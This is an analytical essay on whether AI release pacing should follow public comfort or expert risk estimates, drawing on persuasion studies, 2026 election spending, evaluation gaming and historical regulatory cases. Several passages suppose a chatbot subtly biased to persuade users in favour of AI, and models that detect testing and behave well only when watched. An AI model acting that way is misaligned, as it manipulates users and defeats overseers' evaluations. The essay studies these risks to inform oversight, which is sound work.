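The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Prompting a model to use facts and evidence worked better than prompting it to tell stories or make moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about half a point. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of making so many claims, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An honest chatbot might therefore persuade people about as well as a dishonest one.

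In a follow-up a month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI's toughest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more, largely because it wrote faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, debaters who had received extra coaching tied with it.

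Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

A rough calculation suggests that AI persuasion could come close to changing the result of a pacing rule based on majority opinion. In September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly. To bring that down to half, a company would have to win over 22% of those critics. In the follow-up experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. If the same rate applied here and two-fifths of those conversions lasted a month, about 19% of the critics would still be persuaded, close to the 22% needed.

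No company could do this openly, because it would have to get almost every critic to sit through a political argument with no rebuttal, and then do it again when the effect wore off. A company could more easily train its assistant to be slightly too favorable whenever AI came up. Each conversation would have a much smaller effect, but few users would notice the bias.

### What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

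AI companies and their executives funded both sides of the election fight over AI, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes rules that it thinks would constrain innovation. It received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safety rules, and the non-profit behind it received $40 million from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave such groups more than $180 million in total.

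According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the super PACs had spent $72.3 million on candidates by November 6. Groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules, including some with money from teachers' unions, spent $44.4 million. The total was less than 1% of the more than $11 billion that Koltai reports for political advertising in the election.

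Little of this advertising tried to change how comfortable people were with AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Money from Leading the Future paid for one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups with money from Public First's non-profit also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The donors wanted to elect friendly politicians and worry unfriendly ones. Their spending could change how much attention Congress pays to public discomfort without changing poll answers, so better polling would not prevent it.

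Researchers can't yet say how much difference the campaign money made, but the side that wanted lighter regulation did badly. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

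After that, AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Gage counts three competitive races that Leading the Future entered, all of which it lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one, its loss in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

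That conclusion is convenient for Public First, but a candidate's party probably mattered far more than AI money. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives.

Build American AI, a non-profit allied with Leading the Future, was spending tens of millions of dollars to win voters over to data centres, according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026). In November, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The campaign may not have reached many of those towns, and the industry might have lost by more without it. Still, the result suggests that advertising can't easily overcome people's worries about what is built near them.

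### When does persuasion become manipulation?

A company can try to make people comfortable without making their comfort a less reliable guide to risk. Waymo publishes crash data partly because it wants customers, but a person who reads it and feels safer on city streets has learned something true.

Manipulation depends on hiding something the person would want to know, such as who is paying or what the other side would say. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on the social network X have probably taken money to promote articles about AI, most of which favoured the industry. Few of their posts disclosed any payment. Model Republic is not neutral, since it has ties to the Midas Project, a group that criticises AI companies, but it published its data for others to check.

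One way to test for manipulation is to tell people what they weren't told and ask them again. If followers lose interest in an article when they learn that someone paid for the post, their earlier enthusiasm was poor evidence of what they want. The test also works when every claim is true. If a chatbot gave twenty accurate reasons to release a model and left out all the reasons to wait, a fair test would tell the listener those too.

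Familiarity can increase public comfort without anyone hiding anything or making a false statement. Someone who plans meals with a chatbot for a year may stop feeling nervous about it, and that is probably reasonable for meal planning. But a company could exploit that comfort by giving away a charming product shortly before asking permission to release a riskier one.

### How companies can influence expert estimates

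A developer usually decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what to publish. Suppose a dangerous model fails an unreliable safety test four times out of five. If the developer runs the test once, the model will probably fail. If the developer runs it five times, there is a 67% chance of at least one pass, and it can publish that result alone, which would be true but misleading.

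Meta had such an opportunity with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before launching its Llama 4 models. The version that reached second place was not the one people could download. Chatbot Arena doesn't measure danger, but a company could select safety results in the same way.

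Tests for dangerous capabilities have an extra weakness because a company benefits from a low score and can get one by making little effort to draw out those capabilities. A tester who spends an afternoon trying to make a model help with a cyberattack may fail where a month of skilled work would succeed. Unless the company says how much effort it made, outsiders can't tell whether the model was incapable or the testers gave up early. Even careful tests are becoming harder to trust because models increasingly notice when they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

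Companies can also discourage people who know about bad results from talking. Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after the news site Vox revealed it. Pressure can also be much less obvious. A tester who has delayed two launches may expect to miss the next promotion, even if no manager has said so.

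Funding can influence experts who work elsewhere. The best evidence comes from medicine, because researchers there can compare thousands of studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer paid for them. The sponsored studies seemed no less careful by the usual standards, so the bias may have come from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Someone who pays for AI research could likewise get reassuring answers by choosing the questions, as Ethyl did when it paid for decades of research on lead.

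### What does each defence protect against?

No single defence protects both signals, and each leaves a way around it.

| Defence | Protects against | Doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pollsters with fixed questions | Sponsors who choose helpful wording or publish only the polls they like | Campaigns that change what people think |
| Random samples | Organised groups and fake participants | Campaigns that change what people think |
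| Published methods and data | Hidden choices about weighting, scoring or repeated tests | Tests that nobody ran |
| Outside evaluators | Companies that choose easy tests or bury bad results | Evaluators who need the company's money or access |
| Protected dissent | Managers who suppress warnings | Dangers that no employee noticed |

Random samples matter because people can flood any process that is open to everyone. In 2017 the American communications regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, had produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed repeal had produced 7.7 million. Faking responses is much harder when a pollster chooses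 people at random from a list of home addresses.

But a poll of a random sample will still pick up opinions that someone has manipulated. A regulator could reduce this problem by averaging polls over a year, since more than half of the effect in the 2025 experiments had faded after a month. A company would then have to keep its campaign going, which would be expensive and easier to notice. A deliberative poll offers more protection because participants hear from both sides, provided that the company doesn't write the briefing.

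Outside evaluators are most useful when they can choose their own tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads. One emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both models had passed the official laboratory tests. Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the laboratory test and pollute less during it, so repeating that test would not have exposed the problem. AI evaluators with continuous access to a company could choose tests that the company had not prepared for. They would still need secure funding, ideally from a levy on all developers that no single company could withdraw.

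Protecting employees who dissent can reveal problems that outsiders never think to ask about. California's transparency act protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. An engineer who comes across a problem while working on something else might have less protection, even though she may be the only person who has seen it.

Using medians protects expert panels from exaggeration. If twenty experts each put a risk at 1% and one changes his answer to 99%, the mean rises to 5.9% but the median stays at 1%. However, a median does not protect against an official who chooses the panel to get a particular answer. Fixed rules for appointing members, published before anyone knows which model the panel will judge, would make that harder.

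### Which signal is easier to corrupt?

A company that builds frontier models can manipulate expert estimates more easily than public comfort. It can influence the estimates by cutting a test short or withholding a result, which takes almost no effort and may never become public. To change public comfort, it would have to persuade tens of millions of people while journalists, rivals and campaigners watched. The company also controls whether evaluators can test an unreleased model, whereas independent pollsters can measure public comfort without its permission.

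Outsiders, by contrast, would find public comfort easier to corrupt. A campaign group, a rival industry or a foreign government usually can't interfere with a company's tests, but any of them can advertise, pay influencers or spread a frightening story. They could push public comfort in either direction. A domestic government could corrupt both expert estimates and public comfort, because it may employ the evaluators and appoint the panels, and a president's supporters may adopt his opinion of AI as their own.

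Polls would lose some of their advantage over tests if companies used their own chatbots to persuade people. Nobody has shown that a company has done this to make people comfortable with its releases, and outsiders could monitor for it cheaply. Every month, researchers could use ordinary accounts to ask the leading chatbots the same questions about the pace and dangers of AI, then publish the answers. If the answers from one company's chatbot became noticeably more positive about AI shortly before a launch, a regulator would have good reason to distrust the next poll.

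## How could the two signals be combined in one rule?

A regulator could follow public comfort, follow expert risk estimates, require both, or let the public set the acceptable level of risk and have experts judge whether each model meets it. Requiring both lets the fewest dangerous models through, but it also blocks many safe ones, and it adds little safety if people are comfortable only because experts have reassured them. The last option gives each group the question it can answer best, but it relies on experts being able to measure the risk. British nuclear regulators could measure theirs roughly, but nobody can yet do so for the worst dangers of frontier AI.

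### Four possible rules

| Rule | Who decides | If comfort and estimated risk disagree | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort decides | The public, through surveys or deliberative polls | The regulator follows the public | Popular models with hidden dangers go ahead, while safe but frightening ones wait |
| Risk decides | Experts, using a limit that they or the company choose | The regulator follows the experts | Experts miss some dangers, and they choose how much risk other people bear |
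| Both must be satisfied | The public and the experts, each with a veto | The model waits | Many safe models wait, and dangers that both groups miss still get through |
| The public sets the limit and experts apply it | A legislature or citizens' panel, then experts | The regulator follows the experts unless the public changes the limit | Experts may be unable to tell whether a model meets the limit |

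Suppose the council with the frozen pond consults residents and decides to open it only when the chance of someone falling through on a given afternoon is below 1 in 10,000. The warden drills the ice and estimates the chance at 1 in 50,000. If the public sets the limit and experts apply it, the pond opens even though some residents are still nervous. They can ask the council for a stricter limit, which would apply every winter. But they can't close the pond just by saying in a poll that they're nervous, as they could if the council required both low risk and public comfort.

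A risk limit set by the public does little good if experts can't agree on how large the risk is. If one expert estimates 1 in 50,000 and another estimates 1 in 50, whoever chooses between the experts makes the decision.

Whichever rule a regulator adopts, it should also say in advance what happens when evidence is missing. If the regulator allows deployment unless someone shows that a model is dangerous, a company gains by making its models hard to test. Requiring someone to show that a model is safe before deployment gives the company a reason to help the testers.

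### How many mistakes would each rule make?

Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are unsafe. The public is comfortable with 30% of the unsafe systems and 60% of the safe ones. Expert review passes 10% of the unsafe systems and 90% of the safe ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for frontier AI.

If the public and the experts make mistakes independently, an unsafe system has a 30% × 10% = 3% chance of passing both tests, and a safe one has a 60% × 90% = 54% chance.

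| Rule | Unsafe systems released, of 100 | Safe systems released, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort decides | 30 | 540 |
| Risk decides | 10 | 810 |
| Both, if mistakes never coincide | 0 | 450 |
| Both, if mistakes are independent | 3 | 486 |
| Both, if mistakes coincide as often as possible | 10 | 540 |

If the two tests make mistakes independently, adding the comfort test to expert review stops 7 more unsafe systems but blocks 324 more safe ones, or about 46 for each extra unsafe one stopped. That trade is worth making if the unsafe systems could start a pandemic, but not if they would only give bad tax advice.

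A second team of experts might be a better filter. If it had the same error rates as the first team and made its mistakes independently, the two teams together would release only 1 unsafe system and 729 safe ones. But experts who trained in the same field and use similar tests probably miss many of the same dangers, so a second team would help less than that. The public is more likely than a second team to notice something different, such as how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager.

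### What happens when both tests make the same mistake?

In this example, experts approve 10 of the unsafe systems. If people judged those 10 without knowing the experts' verdict, they would reject 7. But if the experts' approval reassured people enough that they accepted 8, the comfort test would stop only 2. In the worst case, it would stop none and still block 270 safe systems that expert review alone would have released.

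A nuclear reactor has several safety systems so that one can fail without causing a disaster, but a single error can disable more than one of them. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), the Health and Safety Executive, then Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that analysts must allow for such shared failures when they calculate a plant's risk. Its example is the Three Mile Island accident, in which operators misread their instruments and deliberately shut off the emergency cooling.

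Experts and the public could both be wrong for the same reason. A frontier model that could detect when it was being tested might behave well both for expert evaluators and for a citizens' panel that tried it for a weekend, or a company might give both groups the same misleading briefing. A regulator should therefore check whether the public has any evidence that the experts lack before counting public comfort as extra protection.

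People may also reject a system for reasons unrelated to safety. The table counts every public rejection of a safe system as a mistake, but an illustrator who objects to a model because it was trained on her work without permission isn't making a mistake.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

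The ban would apply to development, so it would take effect long before a company had anything to release. It would continue by default if scientists were split or the polls were unclear. Even meeting both conditions wouldn't automatically end it, because the signatories asked only that nobody lift it before then.

One objection is that neither condition sets a threshold or says who would judge whether it has been met. If "broad consensus" means that 90% of the relevant scientists agree, a dissenting 11% could keep the ban in place, while a 51% threshold could let development resume over the objections of nearly half. A supporter can fairly reply that this is a short public statement, not a treaty, and that negotiators could add the details later. But people who want very different rules could sign the same statement, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much support any particular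 rule would have.

It may also be impossible to show that a superintelligence is safe without building one. A supporter of the ban might answer that this is a good reason not to build it. That answer is consistent, but it makes a conditional ban permanent unless somebody can describe evidence that would satisfy the scientists. They might, for instance, ask for a method of control that had kept working on a series of increasingly capable systems, though some would still doubt that it would work on the next one.

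The best argument for giving the public a veto, in addition to the scientific condition, is that scientists have no special authority on who should own the gains from superintelligence. Even a perfectly controllable system could make the few people who controlled it enormously powerful. A signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. However, a public veto could delay cures for years, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe.

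It is less clear that the public has asked for a veto. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* repeats the organisers' claim that 64% of Americans agree with the statement. But those people wanted either proof of safety first or no superintelligence at all, and neither answer shows that they would want a public vote once scientists were satisfied that it was safe.

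### How Britain approved mitochondrial donation

Britain has already approved one controversial technology, mitochondrial donation, after both a scientific review and a public dialogue. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. About 1 in 5,000 children is born with mutations in this DNA that can cause devastating disease. To prevent this, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children, so a mistake could affect later generations.

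*Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) recounts the history from the point of view of the Newcastle team that developed the treatment. An expert panel reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and each time found no evidence that the technique was unsafe. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), launched a public dialogue in December 2012 and reported general support in March 2013. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the treatment by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

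The dialogue's methods produced different results. In *Public dialogue*, Humphris-Bach (2015) reports that over half the people in a representative survey felt positive about the technique. Only an online questionnaire, which anyone could answer, produced slightly more opponents than supporters. In *Evaluation of the project*, Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) judged the exercise a success overall. They thought the workshops, with about 30 people in each of three cities, went particularly well, but found weaknesses in how the organisers worded and ordered some survey questions.

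Opponents accused the regulator of misreporting the results. Writing for a campaign group, Cussins and Shanks (2013) claimed in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?* that a majority of those who answered the questionnaire or sent letters had rejected the technique. By their own figures, about 46% rejected it, which is more than supported it but not a majority. People who volunteer for a questionnaire also tend to have strong views, so the representative survey is better evidence of what the public thought.

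Their other complaint is more serious. After one study worried participants in earlier discussion groups, the organisers stopped mentioning it in later ones. They said it was only loosely relevant, and they may have been right. But if hearing about a single study can change people's minds, their comfort is fragile, and the organisers should at least have reported results with and without it.

Haimes and Taylor (2017), in *Sharpening the cutting edge*, argue that the debate covered too few alternatives to the treatment. Affected women could also adopt, or have healthy children through ordinary egg donation, but officials and politicians rarely discussed this. Haimes and Taylor think these safer options justified demanding stronger evidence that the treatment was safe. Someone consulting the public about a frontier model could make the same mistake by asking only whether to release it. People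 might prefer a release six months later, or one without the riskiest features.

Treatment did not start immediately after Parliament's vote. The expert panel had asked for further experiments, and after reviewing them it recommended only "cautious" use in specific circumstances, according to the HFEA's *UK's independent expert panel recommends "cautious adoption" of mitochondrial donation in treatment*. The regulator licensed the first clinic in 2017. In 2025, Newcastle Hospitals announced in *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment* that eight children had been born with no sign of mitochondrial disease. Three had their mothers' mutations in at most 20% of their mitochondrial DNA, and these mutations cause symptoms only above 80%. The results are encouraging, but the eight children are too few and too young to reveal a rare or slow harm.

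The HFEA's dialogue took about four months and ran while scientists were still doing their experiments, so it probably caused little of the delay. But four months would be a long time to spend on every new AI model. Parliament avoided repeating the argument by approving the treatment once and leaving the regulator to decide individual cases. A legislature could likewise approve a kind of AI use, such as systems that act without human supervision, and have experts judge whether each model meets the conditions of that approval.

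### The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council asked ordinary residents to judge a scientific risk. Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and some scientists feared that a dangerous microbe might escape. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of a creation that might destroy its creator. In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time.

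The city manager, James Sullivan, then had to choose a review board. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected two designs. He expected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members to spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. A board of scientists would have been little better, because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and nearly everyone who understood the subject had an opinion on it. He appointed eight residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nun and a specialist in infectious diseases. They could hire consultants and demand laboratory plans.

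According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. It unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The most important added rule required scientists in labs with the second-highest level of containment to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the lab. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the board saw this as an extra precaution that would cause researchers little trouble.

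Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, said it had educated itself well. Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed, though he thought the extra rule was strict enough for the highest-risk laboratories. In February 1977 the council unanimously wrote nearly all the recommendations into law, and even Vellucci voted for them. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* also required the universities' safety committees to include a representative of laboratory technicians, who would be among the first exposed in an accident.

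The moratorium lasted about seven months. It had little effect on Harvard because its new laboratory wasn't ready, although MIT had laboratories that were. Many scientists later concluded that the original fears had been exaggerated, so the board was probably right to let the work continue.

The board succeeded partly because it could offer more than a yes or a no. A poll in the summer of 1976 might have found that most residents wanted the research stopped, but it would not have shown the council how to make the research acceptable. The board's eight members had time and access to the evidence, and they found a condition that was easy to meet and satisfied almost everyone.

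They were also hand-picked and answered only the question Sullivan gave them. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the early research, told the Crimson that the debate had been almost entirely about accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse. A citizens' board on frontier AI would need a broader remit, because deliberate misuse is a large part of the danger.

### Britain's limits for nuclear risk

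Britain's nuclear regulators came closest to letting the public set a limit for experts to apply. In 1986, after a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield reported that the public had too little information to understand how officials decided what was safe enough. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The Executive did so in 1988, invited comments, published the responses, and revised the guidelines in 1992 after another inquiry.

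| Risk of death per year | What the limit means |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should have to tolerate |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from any large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable, with no need for further costly precautions |

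When a risk is within the tolerable limit but above the broadly acceptable level, the operator must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" for this reason. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust someone to control it, whereas they take an acceptable risk more or less as it is. An AI rule could make the same distinction, so that a company would have to keep improving its safeguards after its model met the limit.

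The public influenced these numbers indirectly, because officials based them on risks that people already ran. They took the limit for workers from the most dangerous common jobs, such as mining at the coal face. They made the limit for the public ten times stricter, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. This argument from revealed preference assumes that people find the risks they take tolerable, but a miner with no other job available might not.

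But because the numbers were public, people could challenge them. Michael Barnes, who ran the later inquiry into a nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted the limit on risk to the public to be ten times stricter there, and the regulator adopted his figure for new nuclear stations. The regulator also left the final judgment on nuclear power's risks and benefits to Parliament and the public.

The regulator struggled with how to limit the total risk from many separate decisions, a question that matters a great deal for AI. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident per 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant, because companies would propose plants one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. With AI, the risks allowed under a limit for each release could add up quickly. If each release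 may carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, 50 releases a year could carry a combined annual chance of about 1 in 200.

### How could experts apply a limit to AI?

Nuclear engineers could estimate a plant's risk from records of how often pumps, valves and other parts failed, then allow for human error. Evaluators of frontier AI have no comparable records, so they can't reliably say whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

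Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest a way around this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A regulator could compare an estimate of each model's risk with a risk limit, or use the limit to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards and then test for those. They favour relying mainly on the second approach, capability thresholds, while risk estimates remain so poor, and think governments should ultimately set the risk limits.

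For example, suppose a legislature will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI helps someone start an epidemic, and experts believe that about 100 people a year would try. To stay within the limit, a model must give each of them no more than about a 1 in a million chance of success. Evaluators can then work out which laboratory steps a model would have to explain to a novice to exceed that chance, and test whether it can explain them. If safeguards reliably stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the limit would permit a model that gave each unblocked attempt a 1 in 10,000 chance.

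These steps still involve guesswork. If 1,000 people would try instead of 100, the capability threshold is ten times too loose. But the guess is now about how many people would try, and a police force or an intelligence agency might know enough to correct it. The legislature can also see which assumption its limit depends on, which it couldn't if a company just announced that a model had passed its tests.

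### What do economic models add?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) try to calculate how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might do lasting harm. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that is more productive and improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. People become less worried as time passes without a disaster.

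The formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) can be rearranged into a simple test. A sector should use the new technology when

b > μ × λ × η × K

Here b is the extra benefit from using the technology this year, μ is the probability that it is dangerous, and λ is the yearly chance that the danger appears if it is. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η, and K is the lasting loss if it can't. Under this rule, a sector should adopt the technology once this year's extra benefit exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

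Suppose μ is 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the chance of getting stuck this year is 0.5%. If getting stuck would mean losing the equivalent of 40 years of benefits, the expected loss is a fifth of this year's benefit, and the sector should go ahead. If it would mean losing the equivalent of 400 years of benefits, the expected loss is twice this year's benefit, and the sector should wait. Each quiet year makes danger a little less likely. If nothing else changed, μ would fall to 10% after about 16 years, and the sector could then adopt the technology.

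The best pace is gradual. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt AI first, and adoption typically speeds up later. A company that doesn't have to pay for the damage it might cause will move too fast.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technological growth can be a reason for slower adoption, if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also makes it much worse to be stuck with the technology if it turns out to be dangerous. For example, if we discount future losses by 5% a year, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2% a year is equivalent to losing about $33 today. If the loss grows by 4% a year, it is equivalent to losing $100 today.

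In their main model, people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Joshua Gans changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He finds that if people learn about harms only by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially when people can reverse it, because it reveals problems sooner.

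For example, a fault that harms one user in every million conversations would first appear after about 100 days at 10,000 conversations a day, or after about one day at a million. Roughly one person gets hurt before the warning either way, so the faster release brings the warning months earlier with little extra harm. This works only if the harm appears quickly and the company withdraws the model promptly, so it doesn't help with slow harms or a pandemic.

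Waiting also has drawbacks, and in *The AI Dilemma* (2023) the economist Charles Jones examined how much risk might be justified to avoid them. In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction, and society must choose how long to use it before stopping. If people value every doubling of their income equally, they should continue for 40 years and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income matters much less to them once they are rich, they should stop after four or five years, at a risk of about 4%. Both answers use the same risk estimate, so better forecasting couldn't settle which is right.

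Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI would also help them live longer, since dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are about equally bad for the person who dies. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction, unlike cancer, would prevent those generations from existing.

If advanced AI could halve the number of deaths each year, now about 60 million, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly 30 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save that many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely could easily believe that a year of safety research would do this. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the total risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, so on their estimate, even a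 one-year delay that removed all of that risk would barely save as many lives as it lost.
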